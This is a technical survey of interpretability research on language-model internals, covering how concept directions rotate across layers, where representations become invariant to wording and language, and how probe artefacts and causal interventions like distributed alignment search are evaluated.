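Some measurements of change with depth follow the whole activation vector instead of any particular content. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) treated the successive activations for a prompt as a path and measured how sharply it bends, using three small models and 150 short prompts. Paths for reasoning and analogy prompts bent by about 41 to 48 degrees per layer on average, compared with 15 to 18 degrees for simple variations in wording. These angles are weak evidence about whether the directions that carry particular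 content change between layers. If a layer adds the same large vector to every input, all the paths bend, but the difference between any two inputs and the direction of every concept stay the same.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a companion to Henry's paper, has the broadest measurement of the directions themselves, covering 29 language models and 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception. Each concept has about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. At every layer, Henry took the concept's direction to be the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token. He then plotted how well separated the groups are against depth, divided the network into segments at the low points between peaks, and compared the directions at the start and end of each segment.

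The average cosine was 0.285, and 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept were below 0.5. To estimate how much of this is noise, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the direction twice at the same layer. In seven models the two versions agreed with an average cosine of 0.970. (By the same arithmetic as for Gemma's word pairs in the previous section, this is compatible with a cosine of only about 0.2 between the differences for two single pairs. The average direction is steady even though individual sentences vary a lot.)

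However, Henry made this check at the layer where the groups are best separated, and acknowledges that the starting layers must be noisier. For noise alone to explain the 0.285, the cosine between the two halves at the starting layer would have to be only about 0.04. That seems extreme, but it may be possible in the first segment, which always begins at the output of the first block, where a single attention step has had to bring everything about the sentence to the last token. The average also depends on how the method divides the network, since the directions can turn further over longer segments. The largest turn within a single layer is a more robust figure, at about 52 degrees (a cosine of about 0.62).

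Henry proposes that a direction turns while the network assembles a concept and then settles. The evidence for settling is weaker. He compared the direction at the end of each segment with the one a layer later and found an average cosine of 0.906. But in 45% of cases the segment ended at the last layer, so he was comparing that layer with itself. In the other cases the average was 0.828, which is still a turn of 34 degrees in one layer, compared with about 45 degrees for a typical layer within a segment. Gemma's preference probes, with cosines of at least 0.8 between neighbouring late layers, suggest a similar or slower rate. Henry also found that directions from just after a segment affected the output more than those from its peak, but this advantage disappeared in a control that used other layers at matched depths.

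Both of Henry's papers are single-author preprints in their second version, and both retract claims made in the first version. *Geometric Evolution Maps* also corrects the data for one concept, in which about 72% of the pairs had reversed labels. Henry tested many models, so the turning is unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture, but the exact angles are less certain.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* reports 34 cases, covering six concepts, in which the separation between the groups peaked at two depths. The directions at the shallow and deep peaks had average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions. As with the preference probes, Henry does not settle whether the network gradually rotated one direction or has two features that both separate the sentences, such as one for telltale words and one for the meaning of the whole. He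 had predicted that the shallow direction would resemble the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility, but both directions were nearly perpendicular to those embeddings, with cosines of about 0.02.

Oskin's measurement has an advantage here because it tests whether many concepts move together. He estimated one rotation between each pair of neighbouring layers from about 250,000 activation vectors of ordinary text, without using the concepts, then tested how well it predicts where the concept directions go. Across the five models, the rotation accounted for 93% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.93$), compared with 76% if we assume that nothing moves. The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. If $R^2$ behaves here like a squared cosine, the shared rotation leaves an error of about 15 degrees, so it removes roughly half of the angle. A steady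 shared turn is hard to explain as one feature replacing another, because replacement would affect each concept differently.

The turn follows from how a layer responds to its input. Approximate what a layer adds to the stream by $Ah$, so that the next state is $(I + A)h$. Any invertible matrix is a rotation combined with a stretch along perpendicular axes. If $A$ is symmetric and not too large, $I + A$ only stretches. In two dimensions, the simplest matrix that turns is

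$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -a \\ a & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which adds $a$ times the vector at right angles to itself. With $a = 0.55$ it turns everything by 29 degrees, as in the one-plane column of the table above. Nothing in a transformer makes $A$ symmetric, since a layer reads and writes through different matrices. Oskin found that $A$ was almost as far from symmetric as a random matrix. So the concepts may turn simply because nothing in the design keeps them still, and the network need not gain anything from it.

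The models are small, and these averages exclude four of the nine training runs, which failed. The size of the turn also doesn't agree well with Henry's. For the original GPT-2, which has the same number of layers and the same width, Henry's average turn per layer corresponds to about 66 degrees. The concepts, texts and methods of estimating the directions all differ, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

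If all the directions rotated together from layer to layer, their turning would be consistent with reports that concepts are stable across depth. Such a rotation changes every direction but preserves the angles between them. According to Henry, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that their geometry was stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Geometry here means how the concepts lie relative to one another, such as similar emotions being close together.

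## Where do language models become invariant to wording and to language?

A program can shift a photograph by ten pixels without changing anything else, but no comparable operation turns a sentence into a paraphrase. So researchers have to define the transformation $T$ for text by example, using pairs of texts that differ in wording or language but share a meaning. In most language models, the representations of paraphrases and translations are closest together somewhere between the middle and the late layers, and those of translations tend to move apart again before the output. The exact depth depends a good deal on how researchers build the pairs and what they compare.

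### Pairs in place of a transformation

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) started from English sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules". ChatGPT wrote a paraphrase of each ("The rules must be followed with care"), and language models translated each into six languages, including Spanish, Turkish and Chinese. Each sentence also had a *syntax twin*, with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars".

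A test of invariance must include texts with different meanings, because a layer that gave every text the same activations would pass a test made only of pairs that share a meaning. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) therefore uses 1,400 groups of texts, each with an anchor, such as "What is the official language of France?", and 20 paraphrases, such as "Which language holds official status in France?". Each group also has ten variants that change one detail ("What is the national currency of France?") and ten that change the subject altogether ("What is the longest river in South America?"). Some cases are ambiguous. For example, "I saw the man with a telescope" may or may not mean the same as "I saw the man who was holding a telescope".

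### How a pair can fake an invariance

Paraphrases usually share words, and shared words alone can make activations similar. A layer that only averaged the word vectors in a sentence would give "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" identical activations, and would place the paraphrase "The hound ran after the cat" further away. Comparing paraphrases with randomly paired sentences doesn't rule this out, because random pairs share few words.

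Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, test for it with triplets. Each has an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. A layer succeeds if

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,d),\ \mathrm{dist}(p,d)\}.$$

A layer would succeed a third of the time if the three distances were in random order. In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, distractors caused errors at every depth, though less often in later layers. Embedding models, which are trained explicitly to place texts of similar meaning close together, almost always succeeded when the distractor replaced a name. They still had difficulty when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

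The same effect appears for single words. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word used in two senses produces more similar activations than two words with the same sense, according to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026). An index of this effect fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2, but it stayed above zero at every layer of all nine models.

Differences in text length can also mislead. Suppose every text begins with a token whose vector is the same in all texts and has length 10, and the other tokens together add a vector of length 1 to the average, which is unrelated from one text to the next. In a text of five tokens, the shared vector contributes $10/5 = 2$ to the average, so two unrelated five-token texts have a cosine of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. For two unrelated texts of 20 tokens, the cosine is only 0.2. Comparing short paraphrases with long controls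 would therefore suggest an invariance even if there were none.

Many studies instead use only the vector at the last token, which avoids the averaging but creates the problem already seen in Othello-GPT. Before the first attention step, the vector at a final question mark is invariant to wording only because it contains no information about the question except, at most, its length.

### Paraphrases from layer to layer

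Acevedo and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At each layer they found the nearest neighbour of every original sentence among the other originals, then checked how close the corresponding paraphrases were to each other, and did the same in the opposite direction. If $\bar r$ is the average rank of these neighbours in the other set and $N$ the number of sentences, their similarity is

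$$1 - \frac{2\bar r}{N}.$$

The measure is 0 for unrelated sets and close to 1 if all nearest neighbours agree. With 2,000 sentences, even a value of 0.7 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in one set ranks only about 300th in the other on average.

The similarity between sentences and their paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens, the similarity between syntax twins, which share a structure but have unrelated meanings, stayed above 0.7 at every layer. The central layers thus make meaning easier to match across wordings without discarding sentence structure.

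They also averaged the activations for a sentence's six translations and removed the direction of this average from the activations for the English sentence and its paraphrase. The similarity between the two fell strongly, so part of what English paraphrases share lies along directions that are also present in the other languages.

This similarity ignores any rotation, shift or change of scale applied to a whole set. If paraphrasing shifted every activation by the same vector, the score would still be perfect, even though the layer would be equivariant, in the sense of the first section, rather than invariant. Rizwan and colleagues measure distances between activations, which is a stricter test of invariance.

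When Rizwan and colleagues averaged over tokens, success on the triplets often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, a pattern absent from the DeepSeek profile. A linear probe for each token's identity was also least accurate around mid-depth, roughly where shared words caused the most errors. Word identity could therefore still influence distances even where the probe identified tokens less accurately. They suggest that the network temporarily re-encodes word identity.

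The same middle layers, at about 40% to 60% of the depth, did worse than their neighbours for classifying and retrieving texts, and the best layers were usually among the last few. By contrast, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) had found in *Layer by Layer* that the best layer was often near mid-depth. Across 32 text-embedding tasks, some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. These results held for transformers and for Mamba, a model without attention.

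Both groups agree that the final layer is often not the best, but they disagree about which earlier layer is. They used different models and tasks. Rizwan and colleagues found no dip in clustering or reranking, two of the tasks in *Layer by Layer*, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Neither benchmark is a pure test of invariance, since a layer can do well on a classification task while remaining sensitive to wording. Skean and colleagues measured invariance separately, but to typing errors such as swapped characters, which are a much easier transformation than paraphrase.

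### Finding the directions that ignore wording

Distances can't single out directions that ignore wording, so Dasgupta and colleagues search for them. For each group, they subtract the anchor's activations from those of each variant and collect the differences in two matrices:

$$S_{\text{sp}} = \frac1n\sum_i \Delta_i^{\text{sp}}(\Delta_i^{\text{sp}})^\top, \qquad S_{\text{sc}} = \frac1m\sum_j \Delta_j^{\text{sc}}(\Delta_j^{\text{sc}})^\top,$$

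where "sp" stands for semantic-preserving (paraphrases) and "sc" for semantic-changing. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top S_{\text{sp}}v$ is the average squared movement along $v$ when only the wording changes. They want directions along which this is small and the corresponding movement for changes of meaning is large, so they maximise

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{sc}}v}{v^\top S_{\text{sp}}v}.$$

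The solutions satisfy the generalized eigenvalue problem $S_{\text{sc}}v = \lambda S_{\text{sp}}v$.

Take a layer with two units. Let paraphrases move the activations by $\pm(3,3)$ and $\pm(1,-1)$, and let changes of meaning move them by $\pm(4,4)$ and $\pm(3,-3)$. Then

$$S_{\text{sp}} = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{sc}} = \begin{pmatrix}12.5&3.5\\3.5&12.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

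| Direction | Paraphrase movement | Meaning movement | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| either unit alone | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 9 | 16 | 1.8 |
| $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of largest variation. Applied to the changes of meaning, it would give $(1,1)$, but paraphrases also move the activations far in that direction. The eigenvalue method gives $(1,-1)$, which neither unit alone would have revealed. This method is the second section's search for the smallest variance ratio, inverted.

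Dasgupta and colleagues plot one group of sentences from a Llama model, which they present as a representative example. The largest eigenvalues generally increase with depth, and they conclude that invariant structure is strongest in the middle to late layers.

The increase may also simply reflect larger activations in later layers. With only ten paraphrases in each group and thousands of dimensions, most directions show no paraphrase movement, and $\lambda$ would be infinite along them. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, so the eigenvalue along such a direction is the meaning movement divided by $\epsilon$. If activations grow tenfold with depth and $\epsilon$ stays the same, this eigenvalue grows a hundredfold even if the code is otherwise unchanged. They normalise the eigenvalues within each layer before choosing which layers to use, which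 removes some of this bias, but the rising curves show the raw values.

Another of their measurements has no trend with depth. They took two groups of sentences and calculated what share of the squared difference between the groups' average activations lay outside the invariant directions. In five model families, that share was between 0.1% and 1.4% at every reported layer after the embedding.

The broadest evidence comes from swapping activations in all 1,400 groups and nine models. Each swap replaced the part of the anchor's activations that lies along the invariant directions with the same part from another text. After the remaining layers ran, the change in the next-word prediction was measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if the two predictions are identical. At the selected layers, the change was 0.03 to 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase and 0.34 to 0.43 when it came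 from a text in the same group with a different meaning. The change from texts with a different meaning grew consistently with depth, while the change from paraphrases stayed near zero.

Some of this growth would occur with any replacement, because fewer layers remain to correct it when it is made later in the network. Replacing everything except the invariant part also had more effect at later layers, whether or not the meaning changed. Replacing that remainder with the remainder from a paraphrase changed the prediction by 0.12 to 0.15, more than the same replacement along the invariant directions. The gap between paraphrases and changes of meaning is better evidence than the growth, although the method favours such a gap. It chooses directions in which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping in a paraphrase along them tends to be a smaller change.

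### Invariant atoms

The eigenvalue method finds separate directions for each group of sentences. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, ask whether one set of directions can serve all groups. They learn 256 directions, called atoms, and write each change of meaning as a sum of at most 32 of them:

$$\Delta^{\text{sc}} \approx \sum_k \alpha_k a_k, \qquad \text{with at most 32 nonzero } \alpha_k.$$

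Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the changes in meaning and penalises atoms that respond to paraphrases. A further penalty keeps the atoms nearly perpendicular. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes differences between activations instead of the activations themselves, and it learns from the paraphrases which differences to ignore.

They evaluate the atoms with two scores. Let $e$ be the squared size of a change of meaning, as measured by the atoms, and let $u$ be the average squared size of the paraphrase differences around the same anchor. *Selectivity* is the average of $e/u$ over changes of meaning. *Coordinate drift* measures how much the atoms' description of a change of meaning shifts when it starts from a paraphrase of the anchor instead of the anchor itself. This drift is between paraphrases within one layer, unlike the turning of directions between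 layers described in the previous section. The changed text cancels out of their formula, leaving only the paraphrase difference, so drift is the average of $u/e$, except that it uses at most five paraphrases per anchor.

For any single change of meaning, selectivity and drift are reciprocals. They give different information when averaged over several changes only because the largest ratios affect an average most. Suppose a layer has ratios $e/u$ of 4 for one change of meaning and 0.25 for another. Its selectivity and drift are both 2.125, so it seems both very selective and very unstable. A layer with a ratio of 1.2 for both changes is less selective, at 1.2, but more stable, with a drift of 0.83. High selectivity can come from a few changes that are easy to separate from rewording, while high drift comes from the hardest ones.

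In LLaMA-3.1-8B, selectivity was already 1.83 at layer 4, reached 1.91 at layer 8 and stayed above 1 up to the last layer. Drift fell from 2.82 at layer 4 to about 1.4–1.5 in the later layers. The later layers probably improved most on the changes that were hardest to distinguish from rewording. In Falcon3-7B, selectivity rose from 1.31 at layer 4 to 1.91 at layer 12, then declined to 1.05 at layer 28, while the coordinates became more stable with depth. Ahtesham and Zhong treat selectivity and stability as related but distinct properties. Given the formulas, Falcon's late layers seem to respond more evenly to different kinds of change, with fewer extreme ratios at either end.

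Selectivity varied a lot with the kind of change in meaning. At the layer used for LLaMA's main results, it was 3.80 for negation and 2.32 for changes of time, but 0.82 for attributes and 0.56 for entities. Changing an entity, such as replacing dolphins with whales, moved the activations less than an ordinary rewording did, even along directions trained to ignore rewording. With random directions, the overall selectivity was 0.79. In these data, rewording usually moves the activations further than a change of meaning does, perhaps because many of the changes of meaning alter only a word or two.

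Very high selectivity values in early layers need particular caution. Gemma-2-9B had a selectivity of 14.03 at layer 4, but Ahtesham and Zhong attribute this to an unusually small response to paraphrases and don't count it as superior structure. An early layer's representation of the last token may not yet contain much information about the text's wording.

The atoms also pass a test that was not applied to the swaps in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. Removing a text's 32 active atoms moved the next-word prediction towards the anchor's, by a median of 7% to 29% of the KL divergence between the two, depending on the model. Removing equally large contributions from inactive atoms had almost no effect. The active atoms' directions therefore affect the prediction, though they account for a modest share of the difference.

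The two papers share an author and rely on artificial paraphrases, so independent replication on natural text would be valuable. Ahtesham and Zhong also trained a new set of atoms at every layer, so their results compare how well each layer separates meaning from wording but don't establish whether an atom at layer 4 has a counterpart at layer 20.

### Two peaks in a large model

In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the layers where classifiers work best get roughly later as the information becomes more abstract. Classifiers read properties of single objects (such as whether an apple is edible) best at layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects at layers 8 to 12, and analogies between two pairs at layers 10 to 15. For the analogies, the classifier has to distinguish "seed and tree, egg and chicken" from the same words with the last two reversed, so it needs information about the relation,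 which stays the same while the words vary. If abstraction simply built up with depth, a larger model should show the same progression spread over more layers.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the classifiers for relations and analogies do best at layers 12 to 16, then worse, and then well again at layers 25 to 33. Qwen-2.5-72B shows the same double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5, with 236 billion parameters, does not. The experiments are exploratory and use only fifty analogies.

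The two peaks are clearest in what the attention and feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. The stream itself may still hold the relation when these additions dip. During the dip, the additions hold more information about objects mentioned about 100 words earlier, so these layers may be bringing in wider context before adding more about the relation. The dip, at about 20% to 31% of the depth, comes too early to be the one that Rizwan and colleagues found at 40% to 60%.

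### Where translations meet and part

A Korean sentence and its English translation share almost no words, so in that respect translations are a cleaner test than paraphrases. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) measured how well DeepSeek-V3's activations for a text in one language predict those for its translation. Prediction worked best in a group of central layers for all six language pairs, and English tended to predict the other languages better than the reverse. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that in LLaMA3-8B and Aya expanse-8B, English sentences shared the most nearest neighbours with their Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean translations in the middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which correlations between languages peaked later, at about three quarters of the depth.

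*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found similar activation spaces in models trained on entirely different languages, especially in the middle layers. Two separate models have unrelated coordinates, so the similarity can only be in how meanings are positioned relative to one another. The comparison of neighbours within LLaMA3-8B also measures only relative positions, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe could still identify the language.

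*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) directly measured distances between translations in NLLB-200, a translation model whose encoder reads the source text and passes its activations to a separate decoder. The paper followed words for basic concepts in 39 languages through the encoder.

| Encoder layer | Distance between languages, same concept | Distance between concepts | Ratio |
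|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.466 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.462 | 3.4 |
| 11 (last) | 0.198 | 0.680 | 3.4 |

From layer 6 to layer 10, the words for one concept moved 43% closer together while the distance between different concepts stayed the same, so invariance increased. At the last layer, the words for one concept spread out again by about 45%, but the distance between concepts grew by 47%, so the encoder kept its invariance relative to that distance. The encoder would have seemed to return to language-specific codes if judged only by the raw distances.

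*When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common account of multilingual models, in which a model first maps its input language to a shared space of concepts, processes the concepts there, and then maps the result to the output language. The paper cites causal evidence for the shared space from *patching*, in which researchers copy activations from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another.

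### Why a model may have to give up an invariance

The last stage follows from how a language model chooses words. The unembedding gives each word $t$ a score $w_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final state and $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that word. The probabilities of "dog" and "perro" then satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(\text{dog})}{p(\text{perro})} = (w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{perro}})\cdot h.$$

Suppose the model should prefer "dog" to "perro" by 1,000 to 1 in an English text, and "perro" to "dog" by the same ratio in the Spanish translation. The right-hand side must then be 6.9 for the English text and −6.9 for the Spanish one. The final state must therefore differ between the two texts, however similar their states were in the middle layers.

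Later layers can't undo an exact invariance, so the middle layers can share a code for a concept across languages but must also represent the language, either in other directions or at other positions in the text. They would then resemble Code A from the toy world, with the concept in place of shape and the language in place of position.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that anything the unembedding reads must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context. To test whether linear readout matters, they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model developed a code that the probe could read, so a nonlinear output allows such a code but does not require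 it. In an ordinary language model, the choice of the next word must be linearly readable at the end, but a concept shared between languages only has to be readable as far as it helps to choose that word.

The argument is weaker for paraphrases. After either wording of the question about France, the model should begin the same answer, so its state at the last token can remain invariant to wording up to the output. In the middle of two differently worded sentences, the next words differ, so the final-layer states must differ too. Methods that combine several tokens include these mid-sentence positions, which may be why the similarity between paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 drops at the last layer.

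A late decline should be less likely in models that don't have to produce the next word. NLLB-200's encoder fits this, since the decoder produces the words. In a similar comparison for images, *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* found that information about meaning was concentrated in the middle layers of autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next piece of an image, and in the final layers of encoder models.

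## How can one tell an unnatural basis from an artefact of the probe?

A probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the layer, so two kinds of artefact can be mistaken for evidence of an unnatural basis. With too few training examples, a linear probe can miss the right direction and fail on a layer that encodes the content linearly. A nonlinear probe can compute the content itself and so succeed on a layer that never computed it.

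### Linear probes in their first form

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, because a probe should measure a layer without changing it. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal solution. A poor score therefore means either that no flat boundary separates the classes well or that there were too few examples to find one that does.

The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million activations per picture, so a probe on all of them would take up several gigabytes. The probes on those layers instead took a fixed random subset of the activations as input. For ResNet-50, the probes took one number per channel, pooled over the whole picture. Pooling discards where in the picture a channel responded, so the 94% error after ResNet-50's first block describes only the pooled channels. The full layer may hold the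 classes in a more readable form.

Pooling also gave later probes more inputs, from 256 numbers per picture after the first block to 2,048 after the last. More inputs make classes easier to separate, but this explains little of the fall in error from 94% to 31%. Of those 63 points, 53 came between blocks with the same number of channels, and only 10 at the three places where the number of channels doubled.

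### Controls for a probe

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. Apart from degenerate cases, a linear probe on $d$ activations can fit any assignment of two labels to $d+1$ examples. With 512 activations and 500 pictures, it can therefore reach perfect training accuracy on labels chosen by coin toss. Testing it on new pictures reveals the memorisation, because it gets only about 50% of them right.

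A probe trained on text can score well on new examples by memorising words. Suppose every word has its own random label, and the test sentences contain the same words as the training sentences. The probe can then score well just by recognising words. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on random labels of this kind, with the same probe and the same amount of data, is therefore more useful than its accuracy on the real labels alone.

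Untrained networks are as useful a baseline for probes as for invariance scores. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before any training. The probe's error fell from 8% to 2% over the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A rise in probe accuracy with depth therefore does not prove that the network has learned anything.

Too few examples can make a clean code look like a lost one. Take two classes centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a layer with $d$ dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Let the probe read along the difference between the two class averages, estimated from $N$ examples. If its threshold lies at the true midpoint, its accuracy on new examples is approximately

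$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d/N}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and $d/N$ comes from the error in the estimated direction. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$, a perfect probe would be right 97.7% of the time. A probe with 200 examples reaches 97% in a layer of 100 dimensions but only 79% in a layer of 4,000. With 4,000 examples, the wider layer reaches 96%. Both layers hold the content equally well, so a comparison between layers needs the same number of examples and, as far as possible, the same number of dimensions. If a probe's accuracy is still climbing as the data grow, its current value is only a lower limit.

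The last control is to leave whole contexts out of the probe's training data, as in the tests of cross-context generalization. This control revealed a weakness in the second preference probe on Gemma-3-27B, which did well on familiar topics but not on unfamiliar ones.

### When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one

If a linear probe still fails after these controls, the next step is a slightly more powerful probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a principled order for trying more powerful probes. They prove that the only families of probes that have a limited number of coefficients and don't depend on the choice of affine coordinates are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds every product of two activations.

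A full degree-2 probe can memorise far more than a linear probe, because on 512 activations it has 131,841 coefficients and the linear probe has 513. Lee and Kondor therefore use only a few products of two linear readouts, $(v_1 \cdot h)(v_2 \cdot h)$. A single product is enough to read shape from Code D. On a task about agreement between tokens, adding one such product to a linear probe raised the AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points in Pythia models, a family of open language models.

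When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, this shows that the activations determine the variable in a fairly simple way, but not that the network has re-encoded it. In Code A, for example, the activations are $(s, p)$, and the product $sp$ gives whether shape and position have the same sign. A linear probe for this variable gets at most three of the four pictures right, and a nonlinear one gets all four. But the layer holds only $s$ and $p$, and the nonlinear probe multiplies them.

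The four points of Code A, labelled by the product, are identical to the four points of Code D, labelled by shape. No probe can therefore distinguish a layer that holds a finished variable in nonlinear form from one that hasn't computed it yet. Other layers can help, because the network has probably re-encoded the variable if an earlier layer held it in linear form, and probably hadn't computed it yet if only later layers do. Agreement between tokens is a relation between two things, so in Lee and Kondor's task the probe, rather than the network, may have computed it.

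A nonlinear probe with enough data and no limit on its complexity would succeed on almost any layer. As long as different inputs produce different activations, the probe could identify the input from the activations and compute the answer itself.

### Does the network use the code?

A probe can also detect something that has little effect on the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness, in Gemma-2-2B. They used cross-layer transcoders to trace which features raised a probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and lowered the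 toxicity score by 0.7.

Part of this separation comes from how the features were selected, since Palit and colleagues chose ones with no traced influence on the next token. For truthfulness, removing the probe's own features still changed 25% of the tokens. Removing the features that toxicity shared with the next token changed 38%, so the network makes some use of toxicity. An experiment on one token also can't rule out an effect later in the text.

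An *interchange intervention* tests use more directly. It starts from a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm. For the toy pictures, the algorithm could work out the shape, work out the position, and report both. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and record one layer's activations for each.
2. In the base's activations, replace the part that supposedly carries the shape with the same part from the source.
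3. Run the remaining layers on the result.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is the source's shape at the base's position.

The share of pairs with a correct prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The output has to depend on more than the shape, because otherwise replacing the entire layer would pass the test.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which directions to replace. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the new activations are

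$$\hat h = A^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,A h_{\text{base}} + D\,A h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

$A$ changes the coordinates, and in the original method it is a rotation. $D$ selects which of the new coordinates to take from the source. Training adjusts $A$ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs.

Code B shows why the rotation matters. Let the base be a square on the right, with activations $(0, \sqrt2)$, and the source a circle on the left, with activations $(0, -\sqrt2)$. Swapping only the shape should give a circle on the right, with activations $(-\sqrt2, 0)$.

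| Part taken from the source | New activations | Matching picture |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | $(0, \sqrt2)$ | square on the right |
| unit 2 | $(0, -\sqrt2)$ | circle on the left |
| the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ | circle on the right |

The first swap does nothing, and the second moves the object as well. The third uses axes rotated by 45 degrees, with coordinates $(s, p)$. In these coordinates, the base is $(1, 1)$ and the source is $(-1, -1)$. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(-1, 1)$, which is $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ in the original axes.

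DAS has to find the 45 degrees by itself. For a direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the swap gives

$$\hat h = (0, \sqrt2) - 2\sqrt2\,\sin\theta\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta),$$

and training moves $\theta$ towards the angle at which the later layers report a circle on the right.

No angle works on Code D. The same base and source have activations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the swap should produce a circle on the right, which has $(-1, 1)$. This requires lowering the first activation by 2, but the swap lowers it by $2\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which is never more than 1. A nonlinear map works if it multiplies the two activations to get the shape and keeps the second as the position. The shape can then be swapped and the result converted back to activations. Suspecting a code like this is a good reason to let DAS use nonlinear maps.

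### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the test meaningless. Their alignment map can be any invertible function from the activations to new coordinates, where the swap takes place. If the network solves the task, any algorithm for that task matches it perfectly under some alignment map. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every possible output each layer has some activations that lead to it, and that the layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

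The map can carry out the whole algorithm itself, like a lookup table, while the network only provides distinguishable states. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables for that input and write them into its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return activations that lead to the output the algorithm prescribes, and the assumptions guarantee that such activations exist.

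Sutter and colleagues first tested this on a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units. It received four vectors and had to report whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" was the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". The hypothesis was that the network computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With rotations, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two equalities were no longer in a linear form there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on the first layer of an untrained network.

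The next experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model's task is to name the recipient. The algorithm has one hidden variable, the order in which the names repeat. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm to this model nearly perfectly before training and at every stage of it, while the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own. The nonlinear maps had evidently learned the task themselves, since they were trained on the algorithm's answers.

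A map that exists in theory can still be hard to learn. Another algorithm for the equality task copies the first vector into its hidden variable, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small. In the task with names, the learned map also failed on test sentences containing names that were not in its training data.

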